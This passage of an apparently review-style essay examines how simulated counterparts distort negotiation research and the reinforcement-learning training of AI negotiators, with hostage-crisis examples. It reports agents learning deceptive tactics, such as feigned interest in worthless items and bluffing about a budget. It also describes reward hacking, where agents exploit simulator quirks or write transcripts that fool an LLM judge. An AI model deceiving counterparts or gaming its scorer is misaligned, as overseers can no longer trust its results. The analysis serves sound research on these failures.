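Andric then tried to isolate what made the difference, mostly with Gemini. There were still no agreements when the agents had room for longer answers, notebooks with other headings, or free private reflection. A ready-made summary of who had softened and how many turns remained also produced none, and Andric concludes that the model has to write the notes itself. The test does not quite support this. The agents who received the summary made only counter-proposals, so it must have shown every turn that nobody had given way, which gave them little reason to concede first.

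Very simple programs could also reach agreement. One of them, with no language model in it, concedes at turn *t* of *T* with a probability that grows as the deadline approaches:

probability of conceding = (t / T)^β

The number β sets how long the program waits. With β = 1, the probability rises from 20 percent at turn 3 to 80 percent at turn 12. With β = 3, it is only about 51 percent at turn 12. Groups of these programs agreed in 14 of 15 runs. Programs that waited for someone else to concede first never agreed, and neither did programs that only made counter-proposals. Andric likens GPT-5.2's behaviour to that of the stubborn programs and DeepSeek's to that of the waiting ones.

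### Whether holding out was sensible

No people played these games, so Andric had no human endings to compare with and used a weaker test, a two-sided plausibility screen. A model fails the screen if nearly all its negotiations end without agreement, and it also fails if nearly all end in compromise, because no documented kind of bargaining among several people always ends the same way. Passing would not make a model realistic. The screen also has to allow for chance, since 15 runs might all end alike by luck. When all *n* runs end the same way, the lower 95 percent confidence limit for the true rate is

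lower limit = n / (n + 3.84)

For 15 runs out of 15 this gives 80 percent, and for all 135 runs with reasoning mode it gives 97 percent. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. People refuse about 16 percent of these offers. Andric modelled the scenarios on real American negotiations over regulations, which reach full consensus only about a third of the time. Frequent failure would therefore have been realistic, but near-certain failure is not. The notes did not produce a realistic spread of outcomes either, since Gemini's agents compromised in 42 of 45 runs with them, too often to pass the screen.

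The deadline rule suggests that the agents may have held firm because it was their best strategy. They lost nothing by holding out, and the prompt told them that the regulator would decide "based on positions taken". Andric objects that the simple programs reached agreement under the same rules, that the notes led to agreement without any change in the rules, and that agents holding out strategically would not have softened and explored as DeepSeek's did.

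The first two answers show that agreement was possible, but not that it was the better strategy. The scenarios attach no payoffs to the outcomes, so nobody can calculate which strategy was best, and the simple programs conceded because they were coded to. The objection, however, defends the models only as solvers, not as simulations of people. People sometimes act against their own interests, such as by turning down free money in the ultimatum game, and it is hard to believe that nearly all of hundreds of human groups would have held out to the last turn.

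A simulated hostage-taker might not fail in exactly the same way, partly because each of Andric's agents saw only the last five turns. An agent without notes therefore had no record of earlier concessions, whereas a simulated subject can usually have the whole conversation in its prompt. The models Andric used are also no longer current. Designers should worry about how much a few lines in the prompt changed the endings. Gemini went from no agreements to 43 out of 45, and neither figure reflects how often people agree. If Ray's designer let the language model decide when Ray gives up, his surrender rate might depend on whether the prompt had a heading for the officer's promises.

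### Customers who lose interest

Simulated people can also make the opposite error and stay interested after real people would have left. Researchers cannot detect this by comparing them with people who play an assigned part, because someone who has agreed to play a customer returning an air purifier does not have to decide whether he wants to return it. In τ-bench, the simulated customer ends the conversation only when the errand is done.

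Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied parents who were deciding whether to spend their own money on a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult child. The service used an AI agent to sell to them by text message. Of 2,790 conversations, 793 ended in a verified payment.

Chen took 374 of the conversations and stopped each at up to three points. At each point, a language model received the parent's profile and the real conversation so far, and wrote the parent's next message. An LLM judge then placed both the real message and the simulated one on a scale of closeness to buying: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4). The measure of error is the difference between the two:

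depth bias = stage of the simulated message − stage of the real message

One parent wrote "Busy", which the judge scored 0. At the same point, the simulated parent asked "How much?" and scored 3, a depth bias of +3. The table gives the averages. It includes results from smaller samples with a DeepSeek model and with an added instruction that the parent may be uninterested, impatient or unresponsive.

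| Average depth bias | Parents who later paid | Parents who did not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude with the parent's profile | +0.09 | +0.40 |
| DeepSeek with the parent's profile | +0.10 | +0.43 |
| Claude with the added instruction | −0.19 | +0.10 |

Among the parents who did not pay, 25.1 percent of real messages were resisting, compared with 13.5 percent of simulated ones. Only 21.9 percent of real messages were considering the offer, compared with 40.1 percent of simulated ones. The share on the point of buying was 4.3 percent in both cases, but the simulated parents kept considering the offer when real parents had begun to resist. The difference was largest after a sales pitch, when 45 percent of real replies and 75 percent of simulated ones were considering the offer. A negotiator who practised with a subject like this would come to overestimate how well pushing works.

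Chen gives most weight to the gap between the two groups of parents. The added instruction hardly reduced it (from 0.30 to 0.29), and Chen concludes that the simulator had learned to act uninterested but not to identify which parents should be. But even a perfect simulator would show some gap, because two parents can have identical conversations up to a given point even though one has privately decided to stop. Nothing in the transcripts shows which one, so replies with the right mixture of interest and reluctance will on average be too keen for the parent who leaves and too reluctant for the one who pays.

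The last row of the table has this pattern, and its two errors nearly cancel out. The instruction may therefore have worked better than Chen thinks, although the data do not show how large a perfect simulator's gap would be. There is firmer evidence that simulators without the instruction were too interested overall, by about a quarter of a stage. That evidence comes from one company in one country, where parents may refuse politely and indirectly, and no person checked the judge's labels. However, the same bias appeared with a judge from a different model family.

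The paper's title also implies more than its experiment tested. Chen tested single messages and did not run any simulated conversation to its end. The comparison covers only points where the real parent wrote something, but a customer who walks away often just stops replying. A test of this kind would likewise miss a subject in a siege who stops answering the phone.

### The same gains from different trades

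Even a realistic result can be reached in an unrealistic way. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, then gave groups of language models the same starting positions. Every player values a green chip at 50 cents, but each has private values, between 10 cents and a dollar, for the other colours. If one player values blue chips at 20 cents and another values them at 90, both can gain if the second buys some from the first with green chips. In each game, every player proposes three trades, which the other two can accept or refuse. Each person played two games and was paid their gains from one of them.

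In the version with three colours, groups of people and groups of GPT-4o agents achieved similar total gains through different trades. The people achieved 59 percent of the largest possible total gain and the GPT-4o agents 62 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4o could therefore substitute for people if only the total gain mattered, but Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 42 percent, could not. People whose offers were accepted gained $1.21 on average and gave about as many chips as they received. GPT-4o agents whose offers were accepted gained only $0.44 and gave nearly 1.8 chips for each one they received. GPT-4o's offers were usually accepted, while people's were refused more often.

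Both models date from 2024, the players could not talk to each other, and each model traded only with copies of itself. The experiment therefore can't show how GPT-4o and a person would trade with each other, but it does show that a designer who checks only the final result can miss a counterpart that gives too much away. A trainee who got used to such generous offers would be poorly prepared for people who expect an even exchange.

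These faults go in both directions, so a designer cannot correct them by making every simulated person tougher or softer. GPT-4o was too generous with its chips and the simulated parents were too interested, but Andric's agents could hardly close a deal, and the angry buyers that Luca and colleagues simulated refused almost everything. The tasks probably account for much of the difference. A chip trade needs only one other player to accept an offer with clear terms, and assistants are trained to be obliging. Andric's negotiations could succeed only if several parties, each with firm instructions, gave way before a deadline, and at any single turn another counter-proposal looked reasonable.

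In a siege, the subject has to agree with only one person, which may make a simulated subject too compliant, but he also has to give up the position he has been defending, which may make it too stubborn. It is hard to predict which will happen, so the designer has to run whole conversations with that subject and prompt, count how often each ending occurs, and compare the results with real incidents.

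### How real incidents end

The largest record of how real incidents ended is probably the FBI's Hostage and Barricade Database System (HOBAS), from which Neller and colleagues drew their 7,216 incidents and which held more than 9,000 by 2021. Grubb (2020), in *Understanding the Prevalence and Situational Characteristics of Hostage and Crisis Negotiation*, notes that it has sixty fields, including one for how the incident ended, such as by surrender, escape, a sniper's shot or suicide. Grubb also cites an analysis of HOBAS published in 2004, in which negotiation or surrender ended 58.5 percent of incidents and the subject died by suicide in 6.4 percent.

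Grubb's own data cover 166 deployments of police negotiators in the English counties of Norfolk and Suffolk in 2015 and 2016. The negotiators filled in a form after each one. Negotiation ended 51 percent of the incidents, the subject surrendered without it in another 28 percent, and firearms officers or other police units ended 11 percent by intervening. The subject was unhurt in 149 cases and injured in one. In another, the subject, a missing person, died by suicide. The data lack this information for the other 15.

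The two sets of records are hard to compare, which makes it hard for a designer to copy their numbers into a simulator. Grubb considers the English 51 percent in line with the American 58.5 percent. But if the American figure includes people who surrendered without negotiating, as its label suggests, the matching English figure is 79 percent. The suicide rates differ by a factor of ten. That may reflect differences in incidents, policing or reporting habits, and it's impossible to tell which from the totals.

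Both collections also mix different situations. In the English data, 44 percent of deployments were for people who were suidical or threatening to harm themselves, and 13 percent were for vulnerable missing people. The most common duration was about an hour. Only 11 incidents involved hostages or other victims, and Grubb does not report separately how those ended. Even if all 11 had ended peacefully, the formula from Andric's screen would give a lower limit of 74 percent for the true rate of peaceful endings. A designer could not tell from these data whether simulated hostage-takers should turn violent once in four exercises or once in a hundred.

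Voluntary reporting to HOBAS adds further doubt, since an agency might prefer to report its successes or might report only its most serious cases. An older database, described in *Hostage Response*, combined official and unofficial sources over ten years, so it doesn't depend on police reports alone, but it can favour incidents that attracted attention. According to *Hostage and Crisis Incidents* (2021), instructors on the 12-day Scottish negotiator course already use Scotland's national database to keep their training realistic, although its data collection also has limitations.

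An overall rate would not be enough anyway, because endings depend on the circumstances. Four researchers at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas (UNLV) analysed HOBAS records from 1982 to 2023. According to the university's summary, features of the incident mostly predicted the ending better than features of the subject did. Negotiation succeeded less often when there were weapons or damage to property, or when police used a bullhorn, and more often when a trained responder made the first contact. The bullhorn may not be what does the harm, since police may use one when the subject won't answer the phone. A designer who copied the correlation into Ray's rules would teach officers that the bullhorn itself provokes him.

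Recorded endings also depend on the officers. The records mostly describe incidents handled by trained negotiators, so a Ray who surrendered to every beginner at the recorded rate would be too easy. Trainers may also want more violent endings than occur in real life, because trainees who see only successes will not learn to recognise a failure. Trainers can openly make violent endings more common, but then they need to know how often violence follows each kind of mistake in each kind of incident. The forms that negotiators fill in afterwards give a rough estimate at best.

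The rarity of violence also limits what a plausibility screen can detect. Andric could reject a model after 15 runs because ending without agreement every time is so far from any human record. But a simulated subject who never came to harm in 15 exercises would look normal. Of the 151 English incidents with a known outcome, 149 ended without injury to the subject, and at that rate 15 real incidents in a row would all end safely 82 percent of the time. A designer would have to run about 225 exercises to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one injury at the English rate. At the HOBAS suicide rate, about 45 exercises would give the same chance of seeing at least one suicide. Either number is practical with an AI system playing the officer. Deciding which rate suits a barricaded man with a rifle is harder, and the English rate rests on only two incidents that ended in injury.

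## How AI negotiators are trained against simulated counterparts

An AI agent that practises with simulated subjects learns only from its scores, so unrealistic endings can distort its training even more than they distort an officer's.

### The training loop

A program draws a scenario, such as the sale of a perfume listed at $70 or a standoff with a barricaded man who has a rifle. The agent and the simulated counterpart talk until one of them ends the conversation or they run out of turns, and a program or a judge scores the ending. The agent then tries the same scenario several more times, and the attempts differ because it chooses its words partly at random. The training procedure compares the scores, updates the agent to favour the better attempts and moves on to the next scenario.

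The aim is to find the policy π with the highest expected reward:

J(π) = E[R(conversation)]

R is the reward, and E is the average over all the conversations that the policy and the counterpart could produce together. In a given scenario, the probability of any one conversation is a product with one factor for each line:

P(conversation) = π(line 1) × C(reply 1) × π(line 2) × C(reply 2) × …

Here π(line 1) is the probability that the agent says that line, and C(reply 1) is the probability that the counterpart answers it that way, given everything said so far. Training changes only the π factors. The counterpart sets the C factors, so it determines what each of the agent's lines leads to. Suppose a threat brings the simulated Ray out of his house 30 percent of the time and a real man 3 percent of the time. The agent learns from the 30 percent, because the formula includes only the simulated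 counterpart's replies.

A common way to compare the attempts is group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Each attempt at a scenario receives a number called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The procedure makes every word the agent produced in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. It limits how much the probabilities can change in one step, and often adds a penalty for drifting from the original model. Comparing attempts at the same scenario is fairer than comparing across scenarios, because some products can be discounted much more than others.

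In crisis training, this means that if Ray surrenders after a conversation in which the agent made one clumsy threat, the threat gets the same credit as everything else the agent said, and only many further conversations can correct this. Also, if every attempt in a group scores the same, all the advantages are zero, so an agent would learn nothing from a subject who always surrenders or one who never does.

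### Scoring a price and scoring a siege

In haggling, arithmetic can do the scoring. A buyer values a camera at $100 and the seller's cost is $60, so they have $40 to divide. At a price of $75, the buyer gains $25 of the $40:

reward = (buyer's value − price) / (buyer's value − seller's cost) = 25 / 40 = 0.625

Neither side knows the other's limit, but the program that computes the reward uses both. Suppose the buyer makes four attempts, pays $75, $80 and $90 in the first three, and fails to reach a deal in the fourth. The rewards are 0.625, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and the advantages are about +1.17, +0.65, −0.39 and −1.43. The procedure therefore discourages what the buyer said in the $90 attempt, although that deal was better than none.

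People may not judge a negotiation by profit alone. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), Oh, Aghazada and colleagues showed 180 online workers pairs of negotiations and asked them to choose the better one in each pair. They fitted a score that combines the buyer's share of the gain, how far the seller came down from the first asking price, and how closely the purchase matched what the buyer wanted. This score predicted the workers' choices better than profit did (0.80 against 0.68, where guessing gives 0.5).

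A siege has no sum of money to divide, so the designer has to choose a score for each outcome. If a surrender is worth 1, a stalemate 0 and a shooting −1, a pushy policy that gets 90 percent surrenders and 10 percent shootings averages 0.80. A patient policy that gets 75 percent surrenders and 25 percent stalemates averages 0.75, so training would favour the pushy one. If a shooting counts as −10, the pushy policy averages −0.10 and training would favour the patient one. The designer cannot get the right penalty from the record of real sieges, and scoring every failure as 0 treats a shooting as no worse than a stalemate.

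Training also requires a way to determine how each negotiation ended. With a coded ending, fixed rules determine whether Ray has surrendered, and the agent gets its point if he has. The result is easy to check, but it is only as realistic as the rules.

A simulated emotional state allows a finer score. The designer could subtract Ray's final agitation from 10 and divide the result by 10, so that an agent who brought him down to 2 would earn a reward of 0.8. This rewards partial progress in a conversation that ran out of time, but it also gives 0.8 to an agent who calms Ray and leaves him in the house with his rifle.

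The remaining option is an LLM judge. In *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* (2026), the judge reads the messages of a simulated person in a conflict, rates the change in that person's emotions from −2 to 2, and labels the conversation escalated, stagnant or de-escalated. The de-escalation score from the judge that Hasan and colleagues used rates how appropriately the simulated civilian responds to the officer, so that judge would need changes before it could reward an officer.

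### Books, hats and balls

Researchers trained AI systems to negotiate in conversation years before today's chatbots. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, collected 5,808 text negotiations in which pairs of online workers divided a few books, hats and balls. The items were worth 10 points in total to each worker, but the two valued them differently and could not see each other's values. If they failed to agree, both got nothing.

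The team, most of them at Facebook, first trained a small network to imitate the workers. It wrote fluent messages but compromised too readily. They then used one copy as a fixed opponent, which served as a model of human bargainers, and trained another by reinforcement learning on 4,086 conversations with it. When the researchers let both copies learn, the conversations drifted away from human language, because the reward depended only on the final division and not on the use of ordinary English. To prevent this, they kept the opponent fixed and gave the learning copy one round of imitation training after every four rounds of reinforcement learning.

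Some agents could also plan ahead. Before each turn, they generated ten candidate messages, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the one with the best average result. The table gives average scores out of 10, counting failed negotiations as 0. The human opponents were online workers who thought they were writing to other people.

| Agent | Score against the imitation model | Score against people | Deals with the imitation model | Deals with people |
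|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 87.9% | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 89.9% | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 92.9% | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 94.4% | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning without planning scored 1.7 points higher than imitation against the opponent used in training. Against people it scored 0.4 points lower, a difference that may be due to chance but is clearly no similar gain. The trained agents bargained harder and tended to rephrase the same demand, and people often chose to get nothing rather than give in. Lewis and colleagues write that the advantage over imitation also held with people. It did among completed deals, but when failed negotiations are counted, it held only for planning on its own and not for reinforcement learning.

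The agents also learned to show interest in items that were worthless to them, then give those items up later as if making a concession. In one conversation, the agent valued only the two hats. It asked for everything except the ball, and when the human refused, it took just the hats and gave up the rest, including the four books it had just demanded. It still scored 10 out of 10. Lewis and colleagues call this learned deception because nobody had programmed it. An agent that simply opened by asking for nearly everything could have produced the same transcript, but the researchers report numerous cases.

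### A buyer trained on prices

Two studies from April 2026 applied the loop to much larger models. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, to bargain for products listed in an Amazon price database. "Verifiable" means a program can compute the reward from the final price without a judge. An untrained copy of the same model played the seller. In each of 60 iterations, the buyer attempted 64 products eight times each, for a total of about 30,000 conversations of at most six rounds.

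The reward was the buyer's share of the gain, as in the camera example, and 0 if there was no deal. If the buyer offered more than its budget or broke the required format, the conversation ended with a reward of −1. For some products the seller's cost was above the buyer's budget, so the buyer's best option was to walk away. A program blocked any sale below the seller's cost, because otherwise the buyer could have learned to profit from the seller's mistakes.

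Liu and colleagues divide the training into four phases:

- **Greed (iterations 0–12):** The untrained buyer opened close to its budget. It soon learned that lower opening offers led to lower prices.
- **Deadlock (12–20):** The opening offers became so low that the seller often refused to deal. Conversations dragged on, and the average reward stopped rising.
- **Concession (20–30):** The buyer raised its opening offers a little, and the deals came back.
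- **Persuasion (30–60):** The opening offers fell again, but this time about 90 percent of negotiations still ended in a deal.

One product was a perfume with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was about $23. The untrained buyer offered $50, then $56, said this was its maximum, and paid it, for a reward of 0. The trained buyer offered $10, then $25, then $30, and said, "I can go no higher," although its budget was $26 higher. The seller accepted the $30 offer, and the buyer's reward was 0.79.

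The name of the last phase may be an overstatement. In the perfume example, the trained buyer mostly made low offers and bluffed about its limit, and the seller had volunteered in its first reply that it could not go below $30. Liu and colleagues also cite longer conversations as a sign of persuasion, but the extra turns may come from negotiations that could not succeed. In their separate figures for products on which a deal was possible, conversations settled at a shorter length in this phase. Sending the seller the same offers without the talk would show how much the wording contributes.

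The tests used 128 products that the buyer had not seen. The table compares the trained buyer with GPT-5.4, the best untrained buyer, at its high-reasoning setting.

| Seller | Reward, trained buyer | Reward, GPT-5.4 | Deals, trained buyer | Deals, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, neutral | 0.77 | 0.40 | 92% | 92% |
| Qwen, begging | 0.70 | 0.38 | 77% | 89% |
| Qwen, insulting | 0.50 | 0.23 | 73% | 64% |
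| Qwen, unyielding | 0.12 | 0.03 | 40% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4, neutral | 0.41 | 0.18 | 75% | 91% |

The untrained Qwen buyer earned a reward of 0.01 against the neutral Qwen seller and negative rewards against all the others. Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, earned 0.34 against the neutral seller. The paper's main text reports lower rewards for GPT-5.4 against the insulting and unyielding sellers (0.13 and about 0) than the detailed results used here, but the trained buyer comes out ahead in both.

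The hostile sellers are a weaker test than their descriptions suggest, because each was the seller from training with a short paragraph added to its prompt, telling it to plead, to insult and threaten, or to refuse almost everything. Only the last row uses a different model, GPT-5.4, as the seller. Against it, the trained buyer's reward fell by almost half, but GPT-5.4's own reward as a buyer fell by slightly more, which suggests that GPT-5.4 is a tougher seller. This is good evidence that the training did more than fit the buyer to one opponent. Still, no person took part at any stage, and the trained buyer failed to reach a deal in a quarter of its negotiations with GPT-5.4. Given Lewis's results, a hard bargainer that has negotiated only with language models should be tested with people before anyone relies on it.

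### Holding out and closing the deal

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) studies both sides of the negotiation. The agents exchange messages but make, accept and refuse offers through separate commands, so a program never has to determine whether a price mentioned in a message is a real offer.

Before any training, five leading models from 2025 negotiated with one another 15,000 times. OpenAI's o3 did best as both buyer and seller. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, then conceded quickly enough to close 96 percent of the possible deals and captured 77 percent of the gain. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most accommodating buyer, got only 24 percent of the gain and closed the fewest deals of any buyer. At least between models, then, a negotiator can hold out for better terms and still close deals.

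Bergemann and colleagues then tried to teach this to two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models first imitated negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself. They then learned by GRPO with GPT-4.1 as the fixed opponent. In the tests they faced GPT-4.1 again and also o3-mini, which they had not met in training. Some results against GPT-4.1 show how the two stages pulled in opposite directions:

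| Measure | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible deals closed, 14B seller | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| Share of the gain in closed deals, 8B buyer | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Sales at a loss when no good deal was possible, 8B seller | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |

Imitation training made the models more selective about which deals they accepted, but reinforcement learning mostly reversed this. After reinforcement learning, the 8B seller negotiating against o3-mini sold at a loss in 6.5 percent of the cases where no deal could profit both sides, which was more often than before any training. The 14B seller almost never sold at a loss in these cases.

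Bergemann and colleagues attribute the agent's deals at a loss to its reward, which gave up to 1.5 points for valid commands and consistent offers, plus the agent's share of the gain. Walking away and making a deal at a loss both added nothing to those points, so the agent had no reason to prefer walking away, and a deal could raise its reward but never lower it. Liu and colleagues did impose a penalty, −1 for exceeding the budget, and their buyer stopped overspending within a few iterations.

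That explains the sales at a loss better than it explains the lower share. After imitation, the 8B buyer closed about 70 percent of the possible deals and kept 40.8 percent of the gain in each, or about 28 percent of the gain overall. After reinforcement learning, it could not have earned more than 20.4 percent overall even if it had closed every deal, so it got worse at something it was rewarded for. Another rule may have contributed. If a negotiation grew too long for the model's memory, the total reward was zero, including the points for valid commands, so an agent that held out for a better price risked losing the whole reward.

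Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their benchmark against people, and the trained models faced only other models. Their result also does not hold for all reinforcement learning. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), small models trained on several negotiation games became more selective about what they conceded.

### Separate opponents for training and testing

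Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, separated training opponents from test opponents more carefully than either April study. In October they trained seller models of four sizes, from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, to negotiate contracts with seven to ten terms. Two GPT models played the buyers in training, and Claude Sonnet 5 and a later GPT model, GPT-5.6-Terra, played them in testing. The seller's reward was between 0 and 1 for a deal, depending on its terms, and -0.3 for no deal, so it could never gain by walking away. That suits a company that wants its contracts signed but would be a poor rule for a buyer on a budget.

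With the same settings for every size, training barely raised the smallest seller's score but raised the largest one's by 0.078. Larger update steps helped the smaller models, and the 4.5-billion-parameter seller then gained 0.089. The 12-billion-parameter seller improved from 0.53 to 0.60. The two test models scored about 0.51 as sellers, so the 12-billion-parameter seller was already ahead of them before training, and training accounts for only part of its final lead.

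Tabacof and Joglekar also found that, with the original settings, about 90 percent of the two largest sellers' gains came out of the buyer's share, while the combined value of the deals hardly changed. With the larger steps, about half of the gain came from the buyer, and the combined value rose somewhat. In one further run with very large steps, most of the improvement appeared against the buyer related to those used in training, an early sign of simulator exploitation. This study had no human buyers either.

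### Training for emotional and emergency conversations

Nobody seems to have published a study that uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to negotiate with a hostage-taker. The closest work is on emotional support and evacuation.

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to comfort simulated people. Each has a personality, a problem, and a hidden intention that the model has to work out. After every message from the model, the simulated person reasons about how the message made it feel and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward. A conversation ends after ten turns, or earlier if the person reaches the emotional goal or the score falls to zero.

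The agent's average score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model. The share of conversations that ended with the person in a very bad state fell from 76 to 9 percent. Agents that wrote out their reasoning before replying did better than agents that replied without doing so, which tended to settle on safe phrases such as "I'm here for you."

Wang and colleagues call the emotion scores verifiable because the simulated person derives each one by stated steps. But those steps are a language model's judgments of how a message would feel, and they cannot be checked the way a price can. DeepSeek-V3 played the simulated people in both training and the main tests. The researchers point out that scores of this kind correlate with an established questionnaire on counselling relationships. This supports using the scores to compare models that were not trained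 on them, but an agent trained on them may find ways to raise its score without helping anyone.

Training on emotional scores also requires a counterpart whose mood can change in response to the agent. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) describes simulated shoppers that were trained towards a preset frustrated ending and became frustrated however well the agent behaved. With such a counterpart, every attempt in a GRPO group would score about the same. When the researchers instead gave the shoppers little patience and left the ending open, frustration appeared in 38.6 percent of conversations with a dry, long-winded agent and 9.8 percent with a sympathetic one.

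In the study closest to crisis negotiation, *DiPS*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026) built an AI operator that contacts residents during a wildfire and tries to persuade them to evacuate. One resident wants to finish his work, and another is a babysitter who doesn't want to leave without the parents' permission. At each turn, a policy picks one of several persuasion styles based on how different human operators had talked, and a language model writes the message in that style.

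The policy learned from recorded conversations instead of new ones with a simulated counterpart. Most of the records came from an exercise in which people played the operator and experimenters answered as the residents, using prerecorded lines. The reward was 1 if the resident agreed to leave and 0 otherwise. The training procedure estimated how likely each style was to lead to agreement, given what the resident had just said. However, each recorded conversation used a single style, so the data contained no examples of switching between styles, which the policy was supposed to learn.

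Even this simple reward was hard to determine. An LLM judge and human annotators agreed on whether the resident had been persuaded in only 72 percent of 90 simulated conversations. The annotators often counted a conditional yes as a success when the judge did not. Crisis negotiators hear many conditional promises, and rewarding an agent for all of them would train it to stop too soon.

Zhang and colleagues tested the operator on simulated residents played by GPT-4o-mini and on people playing the same characters. With the simulated residents, the operator succeeded in 17 of 27 conversations, while a plain language model succeeded in 22. With people, it narrowly came first, with 44 of 54 agreeing to leave, compared with 42 for the plain model. After the researchers gave the simulated residents firmer needs and the operator better instructions, the operator also came first in simulation, with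 92 percent against 88. Because they changed both sides at once, the improvement does not show that the new residents were more realistic.

The AI operators did worst when a resident needed something done. Ross, a van driver stranded with elderly passengers, wants a vehicle. Human operators in the earlier exercise had persuaded him in 27 of 29 conversations, while the AI operators persuaded him in 9 of 18. The AI operators often sounded helpful without committing to send one.

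## How a learner comes to exploit the simulator

An AI operator that sounds helpful but never sends Ross a vehicle could still score well if the simulated Ross accepted sympathy instead. This would be *simulator exploitation*, in which an agent scores well by exploiting quirks of the simulated counterpart that real people do not share. The agent need not intend to cheat, because training reinforces whatever earned a high reward.

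Two other faults can leave an agent with good scores in training but poor results with people. In one, the agent learns to fool the LLM judge rather than the simulated subject. Ray may still be in the house with his rifle when the agent closes with a warm summary of their progress, and the judge labels the conversation de-escalated, although anyone who read the transcript would see that he never came out. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) warn in *LOGIGEN* that agents may learn to write conversations that convince a judge without bringing about the required result.

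A skill that doesn't rely on exploiting the simulator can also fail to transfer. An agent might learn to find out what keeps Ray inside, which helps with real people too, but then struggle with a man who is drunk, mumbles and takes ten minutes to answer. The problem would be that the simulated Ray never spoke like this, not that he gave in too easily.

In simulator exploitation, Ray comes out and the judge is right to count it as a success, but a real man who heard the same words would have stayed inside. In practice, exploitation can be hard to distinguish from real negotiating skill, because a tactic can work moderately well on people and far too well on Ray.

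### How large the gap can be

A formula limits how far success in simulation and success with people can differ. It uses the *total variation* between simulated and real replies, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Suppose that at some point a real man would refuse to talk 60 percent of the time, ask a question 30 percent of the time and hang up 10 percent of the time. For the simulated Ray, the figures are 63.5, 30 and 6.5 percent. The differences are 3.5, 0 and 3.5 percentage points, and half their sum is 3.5 points, so the total variation is 0.035. One could therefore pair the two men's replies so that they match 96.5 percent of the time.

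Now let the reward lie between 0 and 1, let the conversation have *H* turns, and let the total variation be at most ε at every turn. The same agent talks to both men. As long as their replies match, the agent has the same conversation in front of it and behaves the same way. The two conversations can part only when the replies differ, which has a probability of at most ε per turn, and after that the rewards can differ by at most 1. So the gap in expected success obeys

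gap ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^H ≤ H × ε

This is a version of the simulation lemma from reinforcement learning. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) states the lemma in two parts. The first bounds the gap by the distance between the two distributions of whole conversations, and the second breaks the gap down into the errors at each step.

With an error of 0.035 per turn over twenty turns, the simpler formula, H × ε, allows a gap of up to 0.70 between simulated and real success rates. An agent that succeeded in 90 percent of simulated sieges could succeed in as few as 20 percent of real ones. The tighter formula gives a maximum gap of 0.51. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) explains that the usual bound adds new error at every step, so the total probability of error can eventually exceed 1.

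Both numbers are upper bounds. If the simulated Ray differs from a real man only in how much he swears, the outcomes may not differ at all. But small errors can also change the outcomes by as much as the tighter formula allows. Suppose the real man has a 2 percent chance of hanging up for good at each exchange, and would otherwise surrender after 40 exchanges. A simulated Ray who never hangs up then overstates the man's chance of surrendering by 55 percentage points.

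### Why training finds the errors

The limit holds only if ε covers the situations that the trained agent reaches. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) makes this explicit in its version of the lemma, which averages the simulator's error over the situations that the policy reaches. Designers usually measure the error in other situations. Hasan and colleagues, for example, mainly compared simulated replies with real ones after lines that real officers had spoken. An agent in training soon says things that no officer says. If it validates Ray's anger for the twelfth time in a row, no recording shows how a real man would respond, so the simulator's reply is a guess.

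Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that a simulator can be 99 percent accurate on average and still fail at one crucial step, which a policy can learn to reach again and again. The reason is visible if one splits the agent's score in two:

success in simulation = success with people + the simulator's error in the agent's favour

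Training raises the left side, and it can do so by raising either term on the right.

Even a simulator whose errors average to zero will mislead in this way. Suppose that 20 tactics each succeed with people 60 percent of the time, and that their success rates in the simulator vary around 60 percent with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of the 20 will on average appear to succeed about 79 percent of the time. An agent that picks it will still succeed with people only 60 percent of the time, because the tactic looked best only through simulator error.

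In an example with two tactics, patient listening succeeds 70 percent of the time in simulation and 60 percent in real conversations. A stock phrase, repeated whenever Ray pauses, succeeds 90 percent of the time in simulation but only 20 percent in real conversations. At the start of training, the agent uses the phrase in one conversation in twenty. Those conversations get higher reward on average, so training makes the phrase more common and the agent gets worse at real conversations.

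| Conversations that use the phrase | Success in simulation | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71% | 58% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% |
| 100% | 90% | 20% |

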